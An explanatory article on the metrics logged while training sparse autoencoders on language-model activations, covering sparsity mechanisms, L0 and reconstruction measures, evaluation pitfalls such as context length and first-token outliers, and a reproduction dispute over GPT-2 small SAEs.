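# Metrics logged while training sparse autoencoders, and what they do not show

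## Sparse autoencoders and what their training loops report

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break the internal states of a larger network, usually a language model, into parts that a person can understand. Researchers use SAEs in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's outputs by the computations inside it. Nobody can inspect every part throughout training, so training software plots a few numbers that are quick to compute: how many hidden units are active on an average input, how closely the SAE's reconstruction of a state matches the original, how well the language model works when the reconstruction replaces the original, and how many hidden units no longer activate.

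These internal states are called activations. A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a vector, or list of numbers, for each token, and that vector is the activation. In GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, the vector has 768 entries. Some SAEs are trained on activations from the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Others are trained on activations from one component of a layer, such as the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron, a block of ordinary neurons).

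Reading activations one neuron at a time mostly fails because many neurons are polysemantic. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues) describes these neurons as tending to activate for a range of seemingly unrelated concepts. If a neuron fires on both Korean text and legal citations, an observer can learn little from its firing. A common explanation is that the model represents more features than it has neurons, so it stores each feature as a direction in activation space, a particular mixture of many entries in the activation vector, and these directions overlap. There is decent evidence that many concepts correspond to directions, but finding all of them is much harder because nobody has a list of the concepts to look for.

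An SAE looks for the directions without such a list. It learns a dictionary with far more directions than the activation has entries, and it must reconstruct every activation as a sum of only a few of them. This approach assumes that most of what a model can represent is irrelevant to any one token, so a dictionary that can reconstruct activations from a few directions at a time has a fair chance of containing the model's own features.

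### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Write $x$ for an activation with $d$ entries, and $m$ for the number of hidden units in the SAE, where $m$ is much larger than $d$. The encoder turns $x$ into a list $z$ of $m$ numbers, and the decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the activation:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

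$W_{enc}$ and $W_{dec}$ are matrices of weights, $b_{enc}$ and $b_{dec}$ are vectors of offsets, and training adjusts all four. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each hidden unit, together with its column $w_i$ of $W_{dec}$, is a latent, and $z_i$ is the strength of latent $i$ on this token. A latent is active, or fires, when $z_i$ is above zero. The decoder formula is the same thing as

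$$\hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\, w_i$$

so only the active latents contribute to the reconstruction, each adding its own direction in proportion to its strength.

Much of the literature and most dashboards call latents "features", but a latent is a unit of the SAE, while a feature is something the language model itself represents. Whether a latent matches any feature is an open question in each case.

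The classic training loss has two terms:

$$L(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term of the loss is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latent strengths, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to reconstruction accuracy. Without some constraint on the decoder, the penalty can fall even if the same number of latents stay active. Halving every strength $z_i$ and doubling every decoder direction $w_i$ halves the penalty and leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Rajamanoharan and colleagues prevent this by holding every decoder direction at length one. The training code in SAELens, an open-source library that Joseph Bloom and David Chanin maintain, can also multiply each strength by the length of its direction inside the penalty, which has the same effect.

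Researchers want to keep the number of active latents small, and the L1 penalty is a substitute for that count. Gradient descent cannot minimise the count directly because each latent's contribution to it jumps from 0 to 1 when the latent switches on and is flat everywhere else, which leaves no slope to follow.

### Four ways to impose sparsity

SAELens' guide *Training Sparse Autoencoders* marks the first two of the four mechanisms below as legacy and the other two as state of the art.

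The L1 penalty grows with the total strength of the SAE's latents, so training pushes weak ones to zero. It also weakens the strong ones. If a single latent of length one fits an activation exactly with strength $a$, the loss above is lowest at strength $a - \lambda/2$. Researchers call this bias shrinkage.

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values the encoder produces for a token and sets the rest to zero. The researcher therefore chooses the number of active latents in advance, and the loss needs only its reconstruction term.

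JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, leaves values above it unchanged, and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the thresholds along with the weights, using a penalty that approximates the number of active latents.

BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents per token at $k$ across a batch, so one token can use more latents than another. After training, an SAE may receive a single token instead of a batch, so SAELens saves BatchTopK SAEs as JumpReLU SAEs.

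### Why the loop logs proxies

None of these losses measures whether the latents are interpretable and match the model's own features, which is what researchers want. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) states that better reconstruction and sparsity are not the ultimate objective of an SAE, and contrasts this with training a language model. A language model's loss measures its predictions, which are what people use. People use an SAE for its latents, and most never look at the reconstruction.

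The true features of a language model are unknown, so an SAE cannot be tested against held-out labels as an image classifier can. The nearest substitute is to ask people whether the latents make sense, which is slow. Rajamanoharan and colleagues did this in a blinded study. For each latent, a rater looked in particular at the examples that activated it most strongly and decided whether some explanation fitted. Five raters judged 150 latents from SAEs on one language model, and seven judged 192 from SAEs on another. By comparison, the SAE in the SAELens tutorial, on a toy language model, has 16,384 latents, and the largest that Gao and colleagues trained, on GPT-4, has 16 million. Ratings would also be out of date as soon as training continued, and a latent that makes sense to a rater could still be a poor match for what the model represents.

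Training loops therefore log proxy metrics, which are easy to compute and stand in for what researchers want to measure. This is reasonable on its face, because if a few latents per token reconstruct the activation well, and the language model can carry on from the reconstruction, the dictionary has presumably captured something of how the model works.

### One training step

The tutorial run in the SAELens guide trains an SAE with an L1 penalty on the MLP output activations of a one-layer language model trained on simple children's stories. The SAE has input dimension $d = 1{,}024$ and $m = 16{,}384$ latents. The run lasts 30,000 steps of 4,096 tokens each, or about 123 million tokens.

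To get activations for training, SAELens feeds text to the language model, 16 passages of 256 tokens at a time, and stops the forward pass at the layer where the SAE sits, because training the SAE doesn't require the later layers. Neighbouring tokens in a document have closely related activations, and batches made of neighbours can hurt training, so SAELens mixes the activations in a buffer. It fills the buffer, shuffles it, uses half for training batches, keeps the other half and tops up with fresh activations. Each batch contains 4,096 vectors from many different passages. A researcher with enough disk space can instead compute all the activations beforehand, so that the language model doesn't have to run during training.

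In each training step, the encoder computes $z$ for every vector in the batch, the decoder computes $\hat{x}$, the program calculates the loss, and the optimiser updates the weights.

Most of the logged numbers are by-products of computing the loss. The MSE (mean squared error) is the average of the loss's first term, the squared error. L0 is the average number of active latents per token, found by counting the entries of $z$ that are above zero. Explained variance also requires the variance of the activations in the batch, which takes little compute. The size of the MSE depends on how it is averaged. The SAELens training code sums the squared error over the $d$ entries of each activation and then averages over tokens, whereas a sample evaluation function in the library's documentation averages over the entries as well. With 1,024 entries, the second figure is 1,024 times smaller for the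 same SAE.

Detecting dead latents requires data from more than one batch, since a latent that doesn't fire on 4,096 tokens may just fire rarely. The trainer therefore records how often each latent fires. The trainer in another library, from the group OpenMOSS, stores the number of tokens since each latent last fired and a flag for the dead ones. Both methods make a small update per step to a list with one entry per latent.

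Loss recovered measures how well the language model predicts the next token when the reconstruction replaces the real activation, a substitution that researchers call splicing. It can't be computed from the training batch, because the forward pass stopped before the model made any prediction and shuffling separated each vector from its original passage, which the later layers need. The program therefore has to fetch intact text and run the language model through to its output three times: with its own activations, with the reconstructions spliced in, and with the activations ablated (replaced by zeros or by an average). These extra passes take little compute on a one-layer toy model, but on a large model, running them at every step could easily take more compute than training the SAE.

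Metrics that take more compute are logged less often. SAELens sends its metrics to Weights & Biases, a web service that plots training runs, and two settings control the timing. In the tutorial, the trainer logs every 30 steps and runs a separate, more compute-intensive evaluation at every 20th log, or every 600 steps. The full run produces 1,000 points on each training curve and 50 evaluations. An older version of the library defaulted to logging every 10 steps and evaluating every 100 logs, or every 1,000 steps.

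The early part of the curves also reflects the training schedule. The tutorial raises the L1 coefficient linearly from zero over the first 1,500 steps, which the guide recommends to avoid dead latents. The first 50 logged points come from these steps, so their L0 values reflect a penalty below full strength.

In one line each, the four metrics that people most often quote from these dashboards are as follows.

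| Metric | Definition | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The average number of latents active on a token | The training batch |
| Explained variance | One minus the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations | The training batch |
| Loss recovered | The share of the gap between the ablated model's loss and the intact model's loss that closes when the reconstruction is spliced in | Extra runs of the language model |
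| Dead latents | The fraction of latents that have not fired over a stated window of tokens | A running record across batches |

*Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, an early public release, gives an idea of typical values. In its table of results by layer, the SAE for layer 0 explains 99.15% of the variance with an L0 of 12.24 and 80.0% of its latents alive. With this SAE's reconstruction spliced in, GPT-2 small has a cross-entropy loss (the usual measure of next-token error, where lower is better) of 3.32, compared with about 3.3 for the intact model. Calculating a loss-recovered score also requires the model's loss with the activation ablated.

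## Which activations the metrics are computed on

A score such as 99.15% explained variance is an average over a particular set of activations. Whoever runs the evaluation chooses the text, the passage length, which positions in each passage count, and any rescaling of the vectors before the SAE receives them. These choices can change all four metrics even though the SAE stays the same.

### The text, the passage length and the layer

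An SAE can only learn latents for things that occur in its training text, so a good score on children's stories is weak evidence that it will do well on legal documents or code. Joseph Bloom trained the GPT-2 small SAEs in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, the project page for EleutherAI's training library, lists SmolLM2-135M-10B as the default dataset.

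Context length is the number of tokens in each passage that the language model reads. Gao and colleagues used 64 tokens in all their experiments, the SAELens tutorial uses 256, and an example command for Llama 3 8B on the EleutherAI page uses 2,048. The SAELens maintainers advise that longer contexts give better SAEs but slow down training. Bloom noticed, anecdotally, that the number of active latents sometimes grows as a prompt goes on. If that holds generally, an SAE that handles only the first 64 tokens of a passage can more easily combine a low L0 with a low error, and its scores are not directly comparable with those of an SAE that handles passages of 2,048 tokens.

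Even the layer number is ambiguous, because it can refer to the residual stream entering a block of the model or the stream leaving it. SAELens usually reads activations through TransformerLens, a library for reading and replacing vectors inside a model, which gives these two points separate names. Bloom used the stream entering each block, so his layer 0 SAE reconstructs only the embeddings, the vectors that stand for each token and its position before any block has processed them. This is probably part of why its scores are the best in his table. TransformerLens can also alter a model's weights on loading, for instance by centring everything the components write into the stream, and the SAELens maintainers say it is often best to turn this off. Two people who load the same model with different settings may be training on different vectors.

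### The buffer, and whether to hold text out

Shuffling activations in a buffer makes the metric curves less noisy. In the SAELens tutorial, the buffer holds 64 batches of 4,096 activations, which come from 1,024 passages. After shuffling, a training batch contains about four tokens from each passage. Without shuffling, it would contain 256 tokens from each of 16 passages, and its L0 and explained variance would vary with the topics of those passages. Bloom used a larger buffer of about 500,000 tokens. The dictionary_learning library also refills its buffer when half of it has been used, according to a README in the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms. EleutherAI's library computes activations during training and stores none on disk.

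Computing metrics on the training batch is less of a problem for Bloom's SAEs than in most of machine learning, where a network usually scores better on examples it has already fitted. OpenWebText contains far more tokens than any of his runs used, so no run got through the dataset once, and each batch was new when its metrics were logged. He also drew new prompts for evaluation, and said that he was not worried about overfitting in general. This reasoning fails if a researcher stores a modest set of activations and trains on it several times. A fixed held-out set is still useful because it lets researchers compare two SAEs on exactly the same tokens.

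### Padding and the first token

Many programs feed text to a model in rows of equal length and fill the short rows with a meaningless padding token. If the evaluation counts those positions, the averages partly reflect padding. The next-token loss can look very low, since padding is easy to predict. The SAELens example for preparing a dataset puts a separator token between documents so that one row can hold several.

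The same example puts a beginning-of-sequence token at the start of every row, and this token causes more trouble than padding. In many language models, the activation at the first position has a far larger norm (vector length) than later activations, often more than ten times larger. The usual explanation involves attention, the mechanism by which one position draws information from others. Each attention head has to distribute a total weight of one over the positions available to it, even when none of them holds anything useful. The first position is available to every later one and carries almost no information about the text, because nothing comes before it. Models seem to learn to put unneeded weight there, and the huge activation distinguishes that position from the others.

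If every passage starts with the same token, the activation at that position is always the same. An SAE can use one latent to reconstruct this activation almost perfectly, and because the activation's norm is so large, it can account for most of the variance explained in a batch with thousands of ordinary tokens. A batch of 4,096 tokens contains 64 of these activations at a context length of 64, but only two at 2,048.

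The remedy is to discard these activations before shuffling, by position, token identity, or a cut-off on the norm. The same rule has to apply in training and evaluation. An SAE that never trained on first tokens will reconstruct them badly, so the evaluator should keep the original activation at the first position when splicing in the SAE's output. Neither the SAELens guide nor the EleutherAI page describes a setting for this. The SAELens guide refers readers to the library's configuration class for the full list of options, and each SAE published through the library comes with a configuration file that records its training settings.

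### Normalising the activations

Activations also differ in size from layer to layer. *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* plots the norms of activations taken at the MLPs of GPT-2 small and finds that both their mean and their spread change with the layer, with similar effects in LLaMA-2 and Gemma. This matters for the L1 loss. Suppose the activations in one layer are $\alpha$ times larger than in another and the SAE's latent strengths grow to match. The squared error grows by $\alpha^2$ but the penalty only by $\alpha$:

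$$\alpha^2 \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 = \alpha^2 \left( \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \frac{\lambda}{\alpha} \lVert z \rVert_1 \right)$$

So the same $\lambda$ is effectively $\alpha$ times weaker in the layer with the larger activations. Bloom used one coefficient for all twelve layers, and Georg Lang pointed out that this could explain why L0 climbs from 12 at layer 0 to 71 at layer 9. It may not be the whole explanation, since later layers could simply have more features active per token.

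The most common fix is to scale by an estimated average norm. The program runs the language model on a sample of text, averages the norms of the activations to get $\bar{N}$, and computes a single factor

$$c = \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\bar{N}}$$

It then multiplies every activation by $c$ to make the average norm $\sqrt{d}$. Stevens, in *Training SAEs*, recommends this target so that a given $k$ means the same thing for models of different sizes. The SAELens setting is "expected_average_only_in", which an older edition of the SAELens guide called "generally a good idea for all SAEs". Because $c$ is the same for every token, a first-token activation with thirty times the norm of its neighbours keeps that ratio after scaling. If the sample included first tokens, they also inflate $\bar{N}$, which makes the other scaled activations too small.

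Per-token scaling gives each activation its own factor. Gao and colleagues subtracted the mean of each vector's entries from every entry, then divided the vector by its norm, so that every input had length one. The layer-norm setting in SAELens similarly gives the SAE $(x - \mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of $x$. Per-token scaling stops the first token's activation from being larger than the others, but it also removes information about how large each activation was. SAEs are still trained both with and without it. For example, a Hugging Face model card for SAEs trained on Olmo 3 7B Think lists layer-normalised and raw versions for the same layers.

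Mean subtraction can refer to two operations. Per-token scaling subtracts a single number, the mean of the entries in one activation vector. The other operation subtracts a vector, the average activation over the dataset, which centers the activations at the origin. Stevens advises against bothering with the second, since the SAE already subtracts $b_{dec}$ and can learn the right value. The starting value of $b_{dec}$ may still matter. Bloom set it to the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to a sample of activations, and found that this seemed to prevent latents that fire on a large share of tokens. In his earlier runs, such latents had been hard to interpret and had made the statistics look deceptively good.

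### Errors in scaled units

Scaling the activations by $c$ multiplies the MSE by $c^2$, and $c$ differs between layers. Suppose a model has $d = 768$ and the average activation norms at two layers are 50 and 200. Scaling both to an average norm of $\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$ gives $c \approx 0.554$ and $c \approx 0.139$. If the logged MSE (summed over entries) is 30 for both SAEs, the errors in the model's own units are about 98 and 1,560, a sixteenfold difference. Equal errors in the model's units would not mean equally good SAEs either, since an error of 98 matters much less when the activations are four times longer. Scaled MSE does express the error relative to the average size of the activations, but it can make an SAE look better than it is when the activations share a large constant offset, because $b_{dec}$ reproduces that offset without using any latents.

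Some code scales the loss instead of the activations. An older edition of the SAELens guide had a separate option for normalising the MSE, but the current edition does not. A reader who sees "MSE" on a dashboard therefore has to find out whether the code rescaled the inputs, rescaled the error, or averaged over entries.

Before splicing, the program has to undo the scaling. If the SAE was trained on $cx$ and outputs $\hat{y}$, the program puts $\hat{y}/c$ back into the model. With layer normalisation it puts back $\sigma\hat{y} + \mu$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from the original activation at that token. The reconstruction then depends on these two numbers as well as the SAE's latents, but L0 does not count them.

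Forgetting to rescale the SAE's output before splicing it back in may not obviously break the model. GPT-2 and similar models normalise the residual stream each time a component reads from it, so the next component may behave almost as usual. But every later component adds its output at the original size. If the spliced vector is seven times too short, those additions are seven times too large relative to it. The researcher sees only a poor loss recovered and may blame the SAE.

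### The dispute over the GPT-2 SAEs

In February 2024, shortly after Bloom published his SAEs, Sam Marks tried to reproduce the published figures with his own evaluation code. He picked layers 1 and 7 more or less at random. When the results disagreed, he repeated the test on OpenWebText.

| Evaluation | Layer | Explained variance | L0 | Live latents | Loss with SAE spliced in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
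| Bloom, published | 1 | 98.37% | 14.68 | 83.4% | 3.33 |
| Marks, first run | 1 | 92% | 17.5 | 54% | 5.95 |
| Marks, OpenWebText | 1 | 95% | 15 | 46% | 6.45 |
| Bloom, published | 7 | 93.08% | 57.29 | 100% | 3.45 |
| Marks, first run | 7 | 82% | 65.4 | 95% | 4.29 |
| Marks, OpenWebText | 7 | 86% | 59.2 | 96% | 4.38 |

The L0 values were close, but the losses differed substantially. The intact GPT-2 small has a loss of about 3.3, so a loss of 6 at layer 1 would mean that splicing in the SAE severely degraded the model's predictions. Marks thought the cause was equally likely to be a bug in his code or in Bloom's.

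Some smaller disagreements were easy to explain. Marks noticed that Bloom's code did not subtract the mean when calculating the variance of the activations, which inflates explained variance. Bloom agreed and recalculated, but his figures hardly changed. Marks had counted live latents on only 8,192 tokens, which is too few when many latents fire on less than one token in a thousand, and he had said that his count was probably too low. Their MSE values also differed, mostly because Bloom's code divided by the variance and Marks's did not.

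The gap in the loss was harder to explain. Marks suspected that Bloom had counted padding tokens, but Bloom used little padding. Bloom wondered whether Marks was reading the wrong activations, but Marks had already checked that two libraries gave the same activations. The dataset was another possible cause, but switching to OpenWebText made the loss slightly worse. Bloom also suspected that his final evaluation batch was too small, but the loss was still low when he recomputed it over more batches. For a while he thought the two codebases handled the decoder bias differently, and he dropped the idea after testing it on more of Marks's SAEs.

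Logan Riggs, another researcher, found why Marks's loss figures differed from Bloom's. Bloom had trained and evaluated on passages of 128 tokens, while Marks had evaluated on passages of any length. When Marks limited his test to 128 tokens, he reproduced Bloom's results. Both sets of figures were correct for the inputs used. Bloom's post did not list the context length among its training settings, but the layer 0 SAE's configuration card now gives it as 128 on the *0-RES-JB* page of Neuronpedia, a site for browsing latents.

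The reason the SAEs fail on longer passages is less clear. Marks's own SAE for layer 1 of Pythia-70m, a small model from EleutherAI, did not show the same collapse, even though he had trained it on sequences of at most 128 tokens. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the residual stream, so Bloom's SAEs were never trained on the vectors for positions beyond 128. Pythia instead encodes position inside the attention calculation. Marks had also trained on sequences of varying length, which might have helped.

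A later test used GPT-2 small on 100,000 tokens of OpenWebText, in passages of 1,024 tokens. L0 and reconstruction error stayed reasonable up to position 128 and then rose sharply, most severely in the early layers. The position vectors are a convincing explanation for the rise in layer 0, where the activation is just the embeddings, but a less convincing one in later layers, where activations are about ten times larger and the position vector is only a small part of them.

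### What a reported score has to state

Someone who wants to reproduce a score needs to know:

- the language model, how it was loaded, and its numerical precision (the SAELens maintainers find that SAEs often train badly in the 16-bit format bfloat16)
- the exact point in the model, including whether it lies before or after the block
- the dataset, and whether the tokens were new to the SAE
- the context length in training and in evaluation
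- how many tokens went into each average
- the treatment of padding, beginning-of-sequence tokens and any other outliers
- the normalisation, its scaling factor, and whether errors are in scaled or original units
- the formula for each metric, including whether the MSE is a sum or an average over entries

The configuration file of an SAE trained with SAELens already records much of this, but it describes the training run, and the evaluation may have used other settings. Marks suggested reporting the increase in loss both on passages of the training length and on passages of arbitrary length. The first figure describes the SAE on the task it was trained for, while the second is the one people need if they plug the SAE into GPT-2 and run it on ordinary documents.

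## L0, the count of active latents

If $z_i(x_t)$ is the strength of latent $i$ on token $t$, and the evaluation covers $N$ tokens, the formula for L0 is

$$L_0 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[z_i(x_t) > 0]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The inner sum counts the active latents on one token, and the outer sum averages that count over tokens. Swapping the order of the sums gives an equivalent formula:

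$$L_0 = \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the firing frequency of latent $i$, the share of tokens on which it is active. A latent that fires on 40% of tokens adds 0.4 to L0, and one that fires once in 10,000 tokens adds 0.0001.

### L0 and the L1 penalty

The L1 penalty in older SAEs sums the strengths of the active latents, while L0 counts them. If two latents fire at strength 5 on one token and ten latents fire at strength 1 on another, the L1 penalty is 10 on both tokens, but L0 is 2 on the first and 10 on the second. A falling L1 curve may therefore mean only that the same latents are firing more weakly.

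With an L1 penalty, the researcher chooses $\lambda$ and finds out the L0 afterwards. If it comes out too high, the usual remedy is to raise $\lambda$ and train again. JumpReLU SAEs penalise the count itself, but $\lambda$ is still a price per latent, so the L0 it produces is hard to predict. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, the paper that proposed JumpReLU SAEs, also trained some with a different penalty,

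$$\lambda\left(\frac{\lVert z \rVert_0}{L_0^{\text{target}}} - 1\right)^2$$

where $\lVert z \rVert_0$ is the number of active latents on the token. This penalty is zero when the count equals the target. TopK and BatchTopK avoid the problem, because the researcher sets $k$ directly. SAELens uses $k = 100$ for both unless told otherwise.

In a TopK or BatchTopK run, the L0 curve is flat at $k$ by construction, so it carries almost no information. In a JumpReLU run, the curve can make a healthy run look broken for a long time. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* reports that, with the original training method, L0 hardly drops until a billion or more tokens into training, and that raising the penalty coefficient seems to do nothing before then. The SAELens maintainers recommend at least 2 billion tokens for this method, about sixteen times the length of their tutorial run.

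### What counts as active

In a ReLU SAE, L0 counts every latent with a positive value, so a value of 0.001 adds as much as a value of 30. Many of the tiny values are probably false positives, where the latent is active but its feature is absent. Rajamanoharan and colleagues give the example of a toy latent whose encoder output is high when its feature is present and low, but sometimes still positive, when the feature is absent. ReLU lets those small positive values through. Lowering the encoder's offset would remove them, but it would also make the latent too weak when the feature is present.

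In a JumpReLU SAE, a latent with a threshold of 0.5 is inactive when its pre-threshold value is 0.3, even though that value is positive. Code that counts positive values before applying the threshold will overstate L0.

A TopK SAE selects $k$ outputs even if fewer than $k$ are positive, so the selection can include zeros or negative values. Gao and colleagues also apply a ReLU, which sets the negative values to zero and so brings L0 below $k$. They say this almost never happens at reasonable values of $k$. The TopK code that Stevens published has no ReLU and keeps negative values, so L0 is $k$ if it counts non-zero entries but can be lower if it counts only positive ones.

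### BatchTopK in training and at inference

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) defines the batch selection as the $n \times k$ largest encoder outputs in a batch of $n$ tokens, whichever tokens they come from.

For inference, when there may be no batch, they replace the selection with one threshold for all latents:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_X\left[\min\{z_{i,j}(X) \mid z_{i,j}(X) > 0\}\right]$$

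The threshold is the average, over several batches, of the smallest positive value that BatchTopK keeps in each batch $X$. The made-up example below has three tokens and $k = 2$, so BatchTopK keeps six values, the smallest of which is 3. If the smallest value kept in a second batch is 2, the threshold over the two batches is 2.5.

| Token | Encoder outputs | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps | Threshold of 2.5 keeps |
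|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 7, 6, 4, 1 | 9, 7 | 9, 7, 6, 4 | 9, 7, 6, 4 |
| B | 5, 2, 1 | 5, 2 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 3, 2.6, 0.5 | 3, 2.6 | 3 | 3, 2.6 |
| Mean L0 | | 2 | 2 | 2.33 |

Token C has one active latent in training and two at inference. The thresholded form and the batch selection give roughly the same average L0 but can give different counts for a single token, though *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes them as equivalent.

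With realistic batches, average L0 should be close to $k$ on text like the training text. A batch of 4,096 tokens with $k = 32$ keeps 131,072 values, and the smallest of so many will barely change from batch to batch. Larger gaps between L0 and $k$ have other causes. Different text or longer passages can push more outputs over a fixed threshold. The threshold is also in the units of the scaled activations, so forgetting the scaling factor changes L0. Stevens's code keeps the threshold $\theta$ as a running average during training, so it partly reflects earlier weights. If that average is still zero, the code falls back to a plain ReLU, and L0 could be very large.

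The pipeline in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) trains a BatchTopK SAE with $k = 64$ on a model that generates molecules, and it includes a unit test that the batch-mean L0 equals $k$. The test covers the batch selection and would still pass if the inference threshold were wrong.

Some evidence suggests that a well-chosen threshold does little harm to reconstruction. In *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs at an L0 of 64 and picked thresholds that kept the expected L0 at 64. Using the threshold instead of taking the top 64 latents per token raised the explained variance of their BatchTopK SAE by 0.0013. For an SAE trained with ordinary TopK, it lowered explained variance from 0.8577 to 0.8511. Reports should give the L0 measured on the evaluation text with the threshold applied, alongside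 $k$.

### What the average hides

Two SAEs with 16,384 latents each can both have an L0 of 50 even if one uses exactly 50 latents on every token and the other has 20 that fire on almost every token, plus an average of 30 others that vary by token. Those 20 are about 0.1% of the second SAE's latents but 40% of its L0. Whether they fire gives almost no information about a particular token, so for that purpose the second SAE's L0 is about 30.

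L0 also varies between tokens wherever the architecture allows it. In one of their BatchTopK SAEs, Bussmann and colleagues found some tokens with a single active latent and others with more than 80. The peak at the low end came from the beginning-of-sequence token, for which a TopK SAE would still use $k$ latents. Gao and colleagues call using the same number of latents for every token "likely suboptimal". They also found that tokens later in a passage are harder to reconstruct, perhaps because more features are present. With a fixed $k$, L0 can't rise, so any extra complexity appears as reconstruction error.

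Researchers call a latent dense if it fires on a large share of tokens, usually more than 10%. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that in SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model, fewer than 0.06% of latents were dense, even in the SAEs with the highest L0. At 0.06%, an SAE with 131,072 latents would have about 78 dense ones, which would together add at least 7.8 to L0, or 39 if each fired on half of all tokens. The dense latents also tended to be less interpretable than the others.

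Researchers disagree about whether dense latents are a flaw in training. Gao and colleagues looked at the densest latents in many SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small and kept finding the same few. One fires more and more as the passage goes on (about 40% of tokens), another fires mostly near the start (35%), and a third responds to the first position (30%). Some dense latents had a partner pointing in almost exactly the opposite direction. Gao and colleagues guessed that these partners were a symptom of failed optimisation and served to cancel spurious activity in the denser latent.

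Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) interpret the pairs differently in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. A latent's strength can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that varies in both directions along a line. To test whether dense latents come from the training procedure or from the language model, they removed the directions spanned by an SAE's dense latents from the layer 25 activations of Gemma 2 2B, then trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned hardly any dense latents. When they instead removed the directions spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents still appeared.

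I find this fairly convincing evidence that something in the activations is dense.

The evidence about individual dense latents is weaker. The workshop abstract *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that SAEs trained from different random starting points find the same dense subspace but different dense latents within it. Sun and colleagues accept that dense latents may span the model's true dense features without individually matching any of them. They found roles for some dense latents, such as tracking the position in a sentence or promoting next tokens that begin with a particular letter, but explained less than half of them.

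The dispute matters when deciding whether to remove dense latents by penalising them. A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* objected that if these latents are a basis for a truly dense subspace, splitting them into rarer ones could raise interpretability scores while moving the SAE further from the model's own features.

Plotting the distribution of active latents per token and a histogram of firing frequencies alongside the mean would show most of this. The program already computes the per-token counts to get the mean. On the histogram's logarithmic axis, dense latents sit at the far right and latents that never fire do not appear. For a TopK SAE only the histogram helps, since the per-token count is always about $k$. Summing the frequencies of all latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens and dividing by L0 gives the share of L0 that dense latents account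 for.

A random sample of latents can easily miss the dense ones. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that an average interpretability score over uniformly sampled latents doesn't penalise an SAE for having frequent latents that are hard to interpret. In the example above, a random sample of 150 latents has only about a one in six chance of including at least one of the 20 dense ones.

### The sparsity-fidelity curve

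Explained variance and loss recovered mean little unless L0 is also reported, because an SAE can increase both by using more active latents. As an extreme example, an untrained dictionary for GPT-2 small could have 1,536 latents, one for the positive part and one for the negative part of each of the 768 entries in the activation. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly, so explained variance and loss recovered would both be 100%. But its L0 would be about 768, and its latents would just be the entries of the original vector.

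The usual remedy is to compare SAEs along a curve. The researcher fixes the architecture and dictionary size, trains several SAEs with different values of $\lambda$ or $k$, and measures them all on the same tokens. Each SAE is then plotted as a point, with L0 on the horizontal axis and an error on the vertical axis. As the error, Rajamanoharan and colleagues mainly use the increase in the language model's loss when they splice in the SAE, with the fraction of variance unexplained as a second measure. They average over 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens and leave out special tokens.

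Lower error is better at any given L0, so two methods are compared by the vertical gap between their curves. Comparing individual points is risky when their L0 values differ. Bussmann and colleagues criticise earlier comparisons with JumpReLU for this, since researchers can only pick the SAE whose L0 is closest to the target. Gao and colleagues interpolated between points to estimate the error of the other architectures at exactly the same L0.

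The ranking of SAEs can depend on the error measure. On Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU at all three sparsity levels, but damaged the language model's predictions less than JumpReLU only at the sparsest level, $k = 16$. On GPT-2 small, BatchTopK did better on both measures at every sparsity level.

Each point on a curve of reconstruction against L0 has to come from an SAE trained at that L0. Balagansky and colleagues trained TopK and BatchTopK SAEs at one value of $k$ and then changed $k$ at inference. Lowering $k$ worked poorly, and many latents almost stopped firing. To avoid this, they trained a single SAE with a loss that averages the reconstruction error over every $k$ up to 128. It matched or beat the separately trained SAEs on explained variance.

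Dictionary size has to stay fixed because a wider dictionary makes it easier to reach low error at the same L0. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with $k = 1$ could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a latent for every possible activation, but it would reveal no structure. The curve also doesn't show which L0 to choose, and a poor choice can produce wrong latents.

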